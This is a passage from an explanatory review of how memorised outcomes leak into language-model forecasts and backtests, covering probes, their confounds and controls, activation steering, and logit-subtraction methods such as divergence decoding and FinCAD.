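The threshold is zero for a single trial, but it should be about 1.4 a year if the idea was really the best of 500 tested on the same five years of data. Harvey, Liu and Zhu's higher hurdle for new factors comes closest to dealing with this problem, because it accounts for tests by other researchers. But it assumes a rough number of published and unpublished tests, and nobody knows how many of them influenced a particular model's suggestion.

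Neither of Gençay's studies measures this effect. Their ledgers record every evaluation the system ran, but not what the model learned in training. In the first study, GPT-4.1 ended all five of its smaller searches with the same type of strategy, and three of the five winning strategies were nearly identical. Gençay attributes this to a lack of variety in the model's output. The model may also have been returning to strategies it had read about, but the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

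Human researchers also bring knowledge that multiple-testing corrections don't count. Dehkordi and colleagues disclose that five of them had worked on an earlier study whose data overlapped with their test period. An AI research assistant had also accessed some results from the test period before they designed their exploratory analysis, and those results influenced the design.

Raising the trial count in a multiple-testing correction could in principle account for a model having learned which strategies worked before the as-of date, but it does not correct for temporal leakage, where the model has learned which strategies worked during the test period. For example, a model might propose buying large technology companies in a backtest that starts in 2015. Even if it was never trained on a particular share price, it may have learned that these companies did well over the following decade,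 and counting the proposal as 500 trials instead of one would not remove that advantage.

Testing on later events removes this kind of hindsight. Dehkordi and colleagues have registered a plan to run their unchanged system on news published after October 21, 2026, when all their models were already public. For each commercial model, they will measure how much worse its predictions are in the new period than in the original test, then subtract the change for baselines that cannot have memorised the outcomes. They had not run this test when they published their study in November 2026.

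## Can internal probes tell recall from reasoning?

No published study appears to have shown that internal probes can tell recall from reasoning in a forecast. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Probes can detect traces of training data and extract estimates of economic figures, but neither result shows that a forecast relied on a remembered outcome. A probe can also reach high accuracy by learning only which year a question is about.

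### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

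Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probe labels a set of examples correctly. The language model's parameters stay fixed.

Suppose an evaluator examines a model with a training cutoff of December 2023. They collect 500 forecasting questions that resolved in 2023 and 500 that resolved in 2024. For each question, they record the model's activation at the last token of the prompt. They label each question "before" or "after" the cutoff, train a probe on the activations from 800 questions, and test it on those from the other 200.

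The held-out questions are essential because a linear probe with 2,048 weights and only 800 training examples can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. The evaluator should also keep all questions about one event on the same side of the split, or the probe may simply identify the event.

If the probe labels 190 of the 200 held-out questions correctly, the activations differ systematically between the two groups. Memory of the 2023 outcomes could cause that difference, but so could the dates written in the questions. If the probe gets only about 100 right, it has found no useful difference in that layer. A difference could still exist in another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't capture.

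### Four things a probe might detect

Even a probe that detects memory may not give evaluators the answer they need. The table's example is whether US GDP would fall in the fourth quarter of 2023.

| What the probe detects | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on a particular text | An article about GDP was in the training data | Whether the article gave the outcome |
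| The model has stored the outcome | The activations reveal that GDP grew | Whether the forecast used this |
| The model is in a "recall mode" | The model is retrieving facts instead of working through evidence | Whether the facts were public by the as-of date |
| The stored outcome affected the forecast | The model answers 1% because it remembers the official figure | How much the score improved |

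Evidence establishes recall only if it shows that the stored outcome affected the forecast. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) describes memorisation as a prerequisite for leakage rather than a failure in itself.

### Traces of training text

Researchers have most directly tested whether a model's activations reveal that it was trained on a particular text. Membership inference from outputs can be used to test for this with only the model's token probabilities. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained a probe on every layer of Qwen2-7B to separate texts in the model's training data from texts outside it. The AUC peaked at 0.78 around layer 20.

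That test used WikiMIA-2024-Hard, a collection that separates the two groups by date, so a probe could do well by detecting the period a text comes from. Dai and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier given only word counts and simple text statistics, and the probe did much better. But a language model's activations contain far more than word counts, including information from training about the people and events mentioned, so the probe may still have been detecting the period.

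The results were much weaker on two collections where the texts did not divide by date. These were parts of the post-training data of another open model, Tulu 3, and the best AUCs were about 0.55 and 0.61. The gap could be because dates helped in the first test, though the models and training stages also differed.

A further experiment shows that membership tests can miss training that changes a model's score. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B by reinforcement learning on 640 maths prompts, 64 of them from a test set. The reward depended on the final answer, not on the wording of the reference solution. The accuracy gap between those 64 problems and 64 held-out ones grew from 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 15.9). Yet a membership test based on the probability of the solution text stayed at chance, with an AUC of 0.49. When they instead trained the model twice on the solutions,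 the same test reached an AUC of 0.91.

A layer can also hold information that doesn't reach the model's output. Dai and colleagues tested this by predicting each next token from a layer's activations in two ways, with a newly trained probe and with the model's own output layer. They then trained the model further, using a form of reinforcement learning designed to bring out memorised text. This made the output layer's predictions worse overall, but less so for texts the model had trained on. The newly trained probe showed no comparable difference, so the extra training had mainly changed how the model used stored information. The experiment tested only whether the model used that information to predict the next token of a known text, which is much simpler than using a remembered outcome in a forecast.

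### Stored outcomes

If a model has stored an outcome, a probe might extract it even when the model's answer does not include it. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, found something similar for economic statistics. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and compared the number it wrote with an estimate from a linear model trained on Llama's activations. The data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 listed US companies and regions of Europe.

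The linear model usually ranked places and companies more accurately than the written answers did. For the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, its rank correlation with the true values was about 0.16 higher on average. The advantage was largest for obscure statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For common ones, such as population and unemployment, the written answers were often as good or better.

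Buckmann and colleagues suggest that the model had learned enough about US counties in general to support a good estimate of an obscure figure, even if the exact figure was not in its training data. Good estimates therefore don't show that the model had memorised the figures. Their results fit this explanation. The written answers gave the exact population of many counties, while the linear model produced approximate values. They also tested the linear model on states left out of its training, so it had to rely on patterns that hold across the country.

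An evaluator who extracts a good estimate of GDP growth from a model's activations can't assume that the model has stored the official figure, because a model whose training ended at the as-of date might contain the same estimate. In that case, the estimate would be legitimate knowledge.

In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion. They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. For each model, they used 50 labelled questions to calculate the average difference between the activations of correct and incorrect answers, then used that difference to pick answers to other questions. On each of three knowledge benchmarks, every model scored lower with this method than when it chose among lettered options itself, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points.

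The way the researchers obtained the model's answer helps explain why the two studies differ. When Armstrong and colleagues scored the text of each possible answer instead of using lettered options, the activations did better in 34 of the 36 combinations. Activations can therefore appear to contain hidden knowledge when the prompt is simply a poor way to get the answer. Writing an exact number for an obscure statistic is also harder than choosing an option. Forecasting questions usually have well-publicised outcomes and few possible answers, so an evaluator should first try a memory query that makes the model choose between those answers.

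The one large exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the activations beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Nearly all of that accuracy remained when the researchers used only the answers, which suggests that the activations mostly reflected whether a statement sounded true.

Other studies find that activations add less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, controlled for the model's confidence in its output and found that this removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to an error detector that already used output information. This raised the AUC by 0.029 and 0.060 for two models on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task about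 whether identifiers existed in a database. Knowing which identifier the question was about already gave an AUC of 0.98 for one of the models on the database task, so activations could add little.

These studies are about predicting errors rather than leakage, but leakage probes need the same comparison. A probe that extracts past outcomes is useful to an evaluator only if it finds some that a well-designed memory query misses.

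### A direction for reasoning and memorisation

A probe for a "recall mode" would try to detect how the model is answering rather than what it knows. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for questions that need reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", and for questions that need memory, such as the name of the US capital. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

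$$r = \bar h_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_{\text{memory}}.$$

The further a question's activation lies along $r$, the more it resembles those of the reasoning questions. Hong and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question required in MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the position along $r$ in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because they had used the same ratings to sort the MMLU-Pro questions into groups. Programming tasks, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle. Shifting the activations along $r$ also changed the models' accuracy, which suggests that the direction affects how the models answer as well as indicating the type of question.

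The direction is still a poor test for leakage, because the labels describe the question rather than how the model answered it. GPT-4o would probably rate the GDP question as needing reasoning, and its rating would be the same whether the model being tested had a 2021 cutoff or had seen the official figure many times in training. A probe trained on such labels learns to recognise questions that normally need reasoning, including forecasting questions whose answers have leaked.

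Hong and colleagues did find maths problems that fell on the memory side, and suspected the models had seen them in training. Detecting such cases would be closer to what an evaluator needs, but the researchers did not know which problems each model had trained on.

Detecting that a model is recalling something does not show leakage, since it may legitimately remember facts such as the historical recession rate. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Some false answers produced activations that largely overlapped with those of correct ones. A recall signal could therefore come from the recession rate, the leaked GDP figure or a false memory.

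### Probes on forecasting models

In the closest study on forecasts, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would turn out to be correct. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained for forecasting. Their best-calibrated probe separated right from wrong answers about as well as the model's stated confidence did, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe's probabilities were closer to the actual success rate, differing from it by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the stated confidence.

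Such a probe cannot identify leakage, because a remembered outcome and a well-reasoned forecast are both likely to be correct. An evaluator would expect high confidence in either case.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether probes detect influences that the written reasoning leaves out, which is closer to the problem of hidden recall. They removed one news article at a time from the model's prompt. This moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, but in 107 of them the written reasoning did not change beyond ordinary variation. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107.

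This shows that activations can reflect an influence that the model does not mention in its output. But the researchers knew what had influenced the forecast because they had removed it from the prompt. An evaluator can't remove a remembered outcome this way, and the probe does not show where a change in confidence came from.

On 67% of test questions, a larger version of the model gave the same answer when forced to respond immediately as it normally gave after reasoning. A probe for recall might therefore need to use activations from before the written reasoning begins. But an early answer isn't evidence of memory, since the model could also have formed it from the articles in the prompt.

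### Probes that detect the task format

A probe can reach perfect accuracy without detecting the property its designer had in mind. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, showed this with three types of reasoning. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks:

| Type of reasoning | Benchmark | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive (applying rules) | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 |
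| Inductive (generalising from patterns) | ARC-Challenge | 4 |
| Abductive (finding the best explanation) | αNLI | 2 |

A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out questions. But each of the three types came from its own benchmark, so identifying the type was the same task as identifying the benchmark, and a probe trained to name the benchmark also scored 100%. The result therefore does not establish that the model represents the three types of reasoning differently.

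Sahoo and colleagues then used a regression to remove whatever in the activations could be predicted from the benchmark, the number of options and the response length. A new probe trained on the remainder scored about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A probe could still separate the two four-option benchmarks almost perfectly because their vocabulary and subject matter differed enough, so the number of options was not the whole explanation.

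The drop to chance does not show that the model lacks separate representations for the three types of reasoning. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation for type $c$, and $e_i$ the way question $i$ differs from that average:

$$h_i = \mu_c + e_i.$$

Removing the effect of the benchmark subtracts $\mu_c$ and leaves only $e_i$. Since each benchmark contains one type of reasoning, $\mu_c$ includes any real effect of reasoning as well as the effect of format. After the subtraction, all three groups have the same average, so a linear probe has almost no difference to detect. The accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the original probe had detected reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may remove genuine signal. Their data can't separate reasoning from format, so the original 100% accuracy isn't evidence that the probe detected either one.

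The same criticism applies to much of the evidence for a reasoning-memorisation direction. Hong and colleagues took many of their reasoning questions from maths benchmarks and many of their memory questions from factual quizzes. Their MMLU-Pro comparison takes both kinds of question from one exam, which avoids the most obvious differences in format, but the reasoning questions could still come mostly from subjects such as maths and physics, and the memory questions from subjects such as history.

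### Probes that learn the calendar

In a leakage test, the date can be a confound, just as the benchmark can. Questions from before and after a training cutoff differ in their vocabulary, names and topics. A question from 2023 might mention the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, while one from 2024 might mention the Paris Olympics. A probe that has learned these differences will separate the two groups even if the model remembers none of the outcomes.

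In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested how much of a probe's accuracy the question text could explain. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B separated 784 questions from before and after the cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, while always choosing the larger group would score 62.2%. But classifiers given only text features reached 94.0% to 95.2%, mainly because nearly every later question named a year. Kazei treats the remaining 3 points as a sign that the cutoff cue worked, not as evidence about the model's knowledge.

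Models can often infer the period from other details, so removing the year from each question would not be enough. Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that probes on activations could distinguish past events from future ones with 90% accuracy.

The way researchers assemble forecasting questions can make the problem worse. For their audit of written reasoning, Zhang and colleagues took the earlier questions from Autocast, which draws on three forecasting tournaments, and the later ones from ForecastBench, which also generates questions from databases. That was reasonable for their audit, but a probe trained to tell the two groups apart could score well just by recognising database-generated questions.

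In a typical test, the model gets most questions from before the cutoff right and most later ones wrong, so a probe for correct answers may only be detecting dates. To separate the cutoff from the model's knowledge, Kazei also added 153 obscure questions whose answers were probably in the training data but which the model was likely to get wrong, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor. Across all 784 questions, the probe predicted whether the model was right 2.4 percentage points better than the best text-only classifier, but it did 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions.

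Probes sometimes outperform text-only classifiers. One probe, which predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse or give a wrong answer, beat them by 7.4 points. All the refusals were on questions from after the cutoff, and the probe's advantage among those questions was 9.6 points, so the date could not explain it.

### When measures of memory disagree

A probe also needs correct labels, and different ways of measuring memorisation can give different labels for the same model. Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, trained a model to memorise sentences that each contained a secret code. They then trained it further on unrelated data and checked whether its memory had changed. Their three measures, all based on the model's output, were its loss on the first 20 tokens of the sentence, its loss on the code itself, and how often it reproduced the whole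 sentence. A rise in loss means the model assigns the text a lower probability, which suggests a weaker memory.

| Data used for further training | Change in loss, first 20 tokens | Change in loss, code only | Sentences reproduced afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 88%, down from 100% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100%, unchanged |
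| Finding items on a screen, after weaker memorisation | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0%, unchanged |

In the first case, the 20-token measure did not detect the damage because it excluded the code's last few tokens. In the second, it suggested a weaker memory, but about 99% of the change was in the ordinary words before the code. In the third, it suggested a stronger memory, while the loss on the full code suggested a weaker one. The model could not reproduce any of the sentences in that case.

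Fan and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results, and the effects were small. The drop to 88% came from seven failures in 60 attempts, involving only three of the 20 codes. The cases show that the measures can disagree but not how often they do.

The same problem could easily arise with forecasting outcomes. In a long article about a GDP release, only a few words give the growth figure. A measure that averages over the whole article could miss the model's memory of those words, or count familiarity with standard phrases as knowledge of the outcome. An evaluator should therefore measure memory of the outcome itself and check whether the conclusion changes when a different measure is used.

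### Controls for a leakage probe

Four controls would help separate memory of outcomes from the other things a probe can detect.

**Matched questions** keep the subject and wording the same on both sides of the cutoff. For example, an evaluator could ask whether unemployment would rise in each of the months close to the cutoff. They should then train a text-only classifier on the same questions. If it can still tell which side of the cutoff a question comes from, the matching has failed. The evaluator should also include outcomes from before the cutoff that the model can't recall, as Kazei did with obscure facts, so that the pre-cutoff group doesn't contain only remembered outcomes.

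An evaluator can compare models with different training cutoffs on the same questions. Suppose one model's training ended in December 2023 and a similar model's ended in December 2021. The evaluator trains a separate probe on each model to distinguish questions from 2023 and 2024. If the probes are 95% accurate on the newer model and 93% accurate on the older one, nearly all of the newer model's result must come from something other than remembered outcomes, because the older model cannot have learned the outcomes from either year. Even the remaining 2 points could reflect recency rather than remembered outcomes.

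*Masked by Consensus*, by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, shows why this control matters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. In standard tests, probes on other models' activations did about as well as probes on the model's own. A probe that seems to detect a model's private knowledge may therefore be detecting information about the question that any similar model represents.

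**Shuffled labels** test the probing procedure. The evaluator assigns "before" and "after" at random, retrains the probe and checks that its accuracy on held-out questions falls to 50%. A higher score suggests a fault such as duplicate questions in the training and test sets. Shuffling also shows how much testing every layer and reporting the best one inflates accuracy. When Kazei did this, the results showed that advantages of about 1 percentage point should not count as evidence. However, this control cannot detect a probe that has learned to identify the questions' dates, because shuffling also removes the connection between the labels and the dates.

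**Planted-leakage twins** are the only one of these controls that can show whether a stored outcome affected a forecast. Zhang and Stadie have already built such a pair, one copy trained with the outcomes and one without. For each question $i$ with outcome $Y_i$ (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"), an evaluator could measure how far the leak moved the forecast towards the truth:

$$u_i = |P_i^{\text{clean}} - Y_i| - |P_i^{\text{leaky}} - Y_i|.$$

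If the clean copy gives a probability of 0.40 and the leaky copy 0.10 for an event that did not happen, $u_i$ is 0.30. The evaluator would train a probe to predict $u_i$ from the leaky copy's activations, then test it on held-out questions. Random assignment helps because a question's wording then doesn't predict how many documents about it the model received. The evaluator would still need the text-only comparison, since leakage may affect some kinds of question more than others.

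A probe that passed this test might still fail on outcomes that a model learned during ordinary training. The twins learned the outcomes through further training of a finished model, and Dai and colleagues found that different training methods leave different traces in the activations. The evaluator could check this by training models from scratch with and without the outcomes, but that would cost far more.

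No published study appears to have applied these controls to a probe for leakage in forecasts. Until someone does, an evaluator can treat a high probe score as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of recall. A low score would not rule out leakage in the backtest either.

### Access to the model

Probes require access to a model's activations, which in practice means having its weights or its developer's cooperation. Buckmann and colleagues used only open models because, as far as they knew in 2025, no provider of a leading proprietary model gave access to its hidden states. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model therefore can't train a probe on it. Nor can they use a probe trained on an open model, because its learned weights apply only to that model's activations.

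## Does suppressing memory inside the model change its forecasts?

Suppressing memory inside a model can change its forecasts, but nobody appears to have shown that the change equals the effect of leakage. When researchers altered activations or output probabilities, models named fewer future mergers and earned less in backtests. But one method had no reliable effect on prediction-market questions, and another changed results for the period after the training cutoff, whose outcomes the model could not have memorized.

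### Why removal is a stronger test

A linear probe can show that a model's activations contain an outcome, but not that the model used it in its forecast. Removing the outcome from the model tests this directly. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that US GDP fell in late 2023, but a 40% chance after an intervention removes its memory of the official figure. The original forecast then depended on that memory, provided that the intervention changed nothing else that affects the forecast.

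Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this kind of test on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They trained a probe to detect a property, such as a word's part of speech, and removed the part of each activation $h$ that lay along the probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

They repeated this until no new linear probe could find the property. One probe detected the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. Yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions, which were 94.0% accurate before and 94.2% after. Removing part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%.

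Any damage to activations can lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. For parts of speech, accuracy stayed at 89.7% after random removal, so most of the drop after targeted removal came from losing the part-of-speech information. For grammatical relations between words, random removal alone cut accuracy to 12.3%, close to the 7.1% after targeted removal. Both removals had taken out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, leaving the model only 30.

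Researchers can also copy activations from one run of a model into another, which is called activation patching. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing information tests whether it matters to a behaviour, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce that behaviour.

Gao and colleagues split the share of the surprise that reaches a forecast into two factors, $L$ for how well the model has memorised the outcome and $\gamma$ for how much of that memory it uses. Reducing either factor to zero prevents leakage. Unlearning methods are meant to reduce $L$, while a prompted cutoff is meant to reduce $\gamma$.

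### Steering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts an activation $x$ into a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Individual features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a type of date. To steer the model, a researcher sets feature $j$ to a chosen value $\nu$, which changes the reconstruction to

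$$\hat x_{\text{steered}} = \hat x + (\nu - z_j)\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for that feature. A high value amplifies the feature and zero suppresses it. The model then continues its computation from the altered activation.

In *Forecasting With LLMs* (June 2026), Merchant and Levy used this method on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They looked for relevant features with questions from prediction markets, which record what people expected at the time. Suppose a market in December 2022 had put the chance of a 2023 recession at 70%, as economists in the Bloomberg poll did. Merchant and Levy would treat a "yes" from the model as time-aware reasoning, because it agrees with the market favourite, and a "no" as look-ahead, because it matches the eventual outcome.

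The contrast works only when the favourite lost. It would reveal nothing on the GDP question, where both answers are "no".

Merchant and Levy asked each question four times and kept only the questions whose four answers matched. They then ranked features by how much more often they were active in one group than in the other. They discarded features that seemed to reflect the particular set of questions, which left five candidates for Gemma, two for time-awareness and three for look-ahead.

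This labelling assumes that the model can recall every outcome and has no forecasting advantage over the market. If a model could no longer recall an outcome, but its forecast differed from the market's because of sound reasoning, its correct answer would still count as look-ahead.

### What steering changed

Merchant and Levy tested the features on two other tasks. In the first, the model had to name three companies that a given firm might want to buy, as of a date about a year before a real deal became public. In the second, it had to predict what would drive a drug company's growth. They counted an answer as look-ahead if it named the eventual target in the first task, or a drug or joint venture that was not yet public in the second.

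Amplifying one of Gemma's time-awareness features, labelled "by and before", reduced look-ahead on these tasks, and Qwen showed a similar effect. Without steering, Qwen named Inmarsat as a target for Viasat in five of eight answers and Activision Blizzard as a target for Microsoft in seven of eight. Amplifying a feature reduced those counts to two and three, respectively. These are selected examples, but they show that the effect can be large.

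Suppressing the candidate look-ahead features did not help. Steering also had no reliable effect on the market questions used to find the features, even without the multiple-choice options. Merchant and Levy suggest that the model may not know what people expected at the time, so steering it away from the actual outcome does not lead it to the one people favoured then. In the merger task, by contrast, the model can avoid the real target by naming any of many plausible companies. Forecasting benchmarks mostly resemble the market questions, so steering failed on the kind of task where evaluators most need it.

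The steered model's reasoning shows that it could still recall the deals. On the Microsoft question, it wrote that the Activision deal was "Not known in Jan 2021" and named other companies. One was Discord, which it included after recalling that Microsoft's bid for the company had failed. In Gao and colleagues' terms, steering had reduced $\gamma$ but not $L$.

It may also have overcorrected. In the same reasoning, it mentioned earlier speculation about Activision, so an honest analyst in January 2021 might have named the company. A model that rejects a company because it remembers the deal is still letting the outcome affect its forecast.

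Some features reduced measured look-ahead for the wrong reason. One in Qwen seemed to disrupt the model's ability to identify which period the question was about, though its answers remained coherent. Merchant and Levy call such features "time-confused". A model that answers a 2021 question as if it were 2015 won't mention a 2022 merger, but it won't use evidence from 2020 either. An evaluator can detect this by asking about facts that became public shortly before the as-of date.

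### Why suppressing look-ahead features may have failed

Suppressing features did not reduce look-ahead, but this is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using memory. Merchant and Levy chose features by when they were active, and those may not be the features that drive the answer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features in Gemma 2 rarely both respond strongly to the input and drive the output. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it either had no effect or made the model repeat "school". Another made the model write coherently about hair but did not respond to words about hair in the input. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

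*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Merchant and Levy's candidate look-ahead features had labels such as "dates and years", so they may have detected only dates in the prompt.

Memory can also reach the answer by more than one path. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how a year in the prompt changes the answer to unfinished sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The right answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. They blocked and replaced signals inside four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found two routes:

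- The year changes the model's representation of the person, which the model then uses to produce the answer.
- The last word of the prompt draws on the year directly, and later layers turn that signal into a preference for one answer.

Both routes helped on their own in 73% to 82% of the queries where at least one did, so blocking one may leave the model able to recall the right club. The two routes' effects roughly added up, and together they accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's influence. An evaluator who suppresses one component and sees no change can't rule out that the forecast relied on memory.

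An earlier study, *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), disabled individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. This lowered accuracy on time-specific facts by 3 to 9 percentage points and barely affected other knowledge. In one model, accuracy on these facts fell from 35.4% to 26.0%, so most of the recall remained.

Both studies concern facts that the model recalls for a stated year. Neither traces a forecast made from an earlier as-of date.

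### Tracing an answer to its source

Training-data attribution is meant to identify the training documents that influenced a model's output. If it worked for forecasts, an evaluator could check whether a 1% answer on the GDP question came from the official release or from 2022 commentary.

Current attribution methods perform poorly even on plain facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested several on Llama 3.2 1B, and the best ranked 45% of the supporting documents among its top 50 results, compared with 86% for ordinary word search. But word search ignores the model, so it can find an article about GDP without showing that the article affected the forecast. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) found that the documents that influence a prediction are not always the ones that state the fact.

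*DataDignity* (2026) trains models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, so the source of each answer is known and attribution is easier to test. Researchers could do the same with invented outcomes of dated events. None of these studies tested forecasts.

### Subtracting memory from the output

Another approach leaves the activations alone and changes the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, call their version divergence decoding. They train one small model, $p$, on the information to forget and another, $q$, on information to keep. They then adjust the logits of the large model $P$:

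$$\hat\ell = \ell_P + \alpha\,(\ell_q - \ell_p).$$

If a token is much more likely under $p$ than under $q$, the adjustment makes the large model less likely to output it. The strength $\alpha$ controls by how much.

The example below applies this to the GDP question, using invented figures. The large model gives a 1% chance of a fall, $p$ gives 10%, and $q$ gives 43.5%, the same as the professionals' forecast.

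| Strength $\alpha$ | Adjusted chance of a fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 77% |

A strength of about 2.2 would reproduce the professionals' forecast, but in practice the evaluator doesn't know what the twin would have answered. *Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026), a fuller version of the study, warns about overshooting. If people had put the chance of a recession at 20%, an over-corrected model trained on text about that recession would put it below 20%.

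The 2025 study tested the method on 41 large mergers that Gemma 3 27B remembered and its 4-billion-parameter version mostly did not. Divergence decoding significantly reduced how often the large model named the real targets. The large model's score on the MMLU exam fell from 77.9% to 77.6%, or to 75.1% with a variant that blocks the most suspect tokens. Merchant and Levy did not test the method on mergers after the cutoff.

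They also knew which 41 deals to remove. A real backtest requires the model to forget everything published after the as-of date, including outcomes the evaluator hasn't thought of. Later text also repeats older facts, which the model should keep. The method is also sensitive to format. The two small models may format answers differently, and subtracting their logits then adds noise.

### FinCAD

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, avoid training extra models. Their method, FinCAD, runs one model on two prompts. One contains the company, the date and the financial data. The other leaves out the data and asks the model to recall what it knows. FinCAD combines the logits as

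$$\hat\ell = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{recall}}.$$

FinCAD sets the strength $\alpha$ separately for each company and date. It has the model complete a sentence on whether the share price then went up or down. FinCAD raises $\alpha$ if the model is more confident than usual for that company, and if its confidence varies a lot between dates. A constant belief that Nvidia is a strong company should therefore have little effect on $\alpha$.

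The formula weakens memory less than it seems to. Suppose the logits in the data prompt are the sum of evidence $e$ and memory $m$, and the recall prompt produces exactly the same memory. Then

$$(1+\alpha)(e+m) - \alpha m = (1+\alpha)e + m.$$

The memory is still there in full, and FinCAD has only amplified the evidence. FinCAD cancels the memory only if the recall prompt elicits it $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ times as strongly as the data prompt does, which is twice as strongly at $\alpha = 1$.

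Li and colleagues let models trade one US stock at a time, using summaries of past prices. The table shows the average change in final portfolio value when the researchers switched on FinCAD. The large companies are Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. Every model's cutoff falls between the two periods.

| Model and companies | 2010–2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B, five large | −19.1% | 0.0% |
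| Qwen2.5-14B, five large | −45.4% | +1.8% |
| Phi-4-14B, six smaller | +21.0% | +8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, six smaller | +6.1% | +21.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, six smaller | −6.3% | +1.7% |
| Starling-7B, six smaller | −50.2% | +13.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B, six smaller | +33.5% | +16.6% |

For the large companies, FinCAD lowered returns before the cutoff and hardly changed them afterward, as one would expect if it removed memory. But Phi-4's returns did not change at all afterward because FinCAD set $\alpha$ to zero on every trading day in 2025, which left the model's output identical. That result therefore doesn't show that the method is harmless when it is active. Li and colleagues had also used the models' confidence after the cutoff, though not the outcomes, to set the scale for $\alpha$.

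For smaller companies, FinCAD changed Qwen's results more in 2025, when Qwen had no outcomes to remember, than in the earlier period, which is a problem for the method. Each figure comes from a single run with random sampling, so much of this difference could be noise, but so could much of the falls for large companies. Llama's returns on large companies rose rather than fell in the earlier period, by 26.5%, mainly because of Apple.

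A lower return is also weak evidence that FinCAD removed memory. Buying Nvidia at the start of the earlier period and holding it would have turned $100,000 into about $1.4 million, so almost any disturbance that made a model hold fewer shares would have reduced its profit. Subtracting the logits of an irrelevant prompt at the same strength would test this, much as Elazar and colleagues removed random directions as a control.

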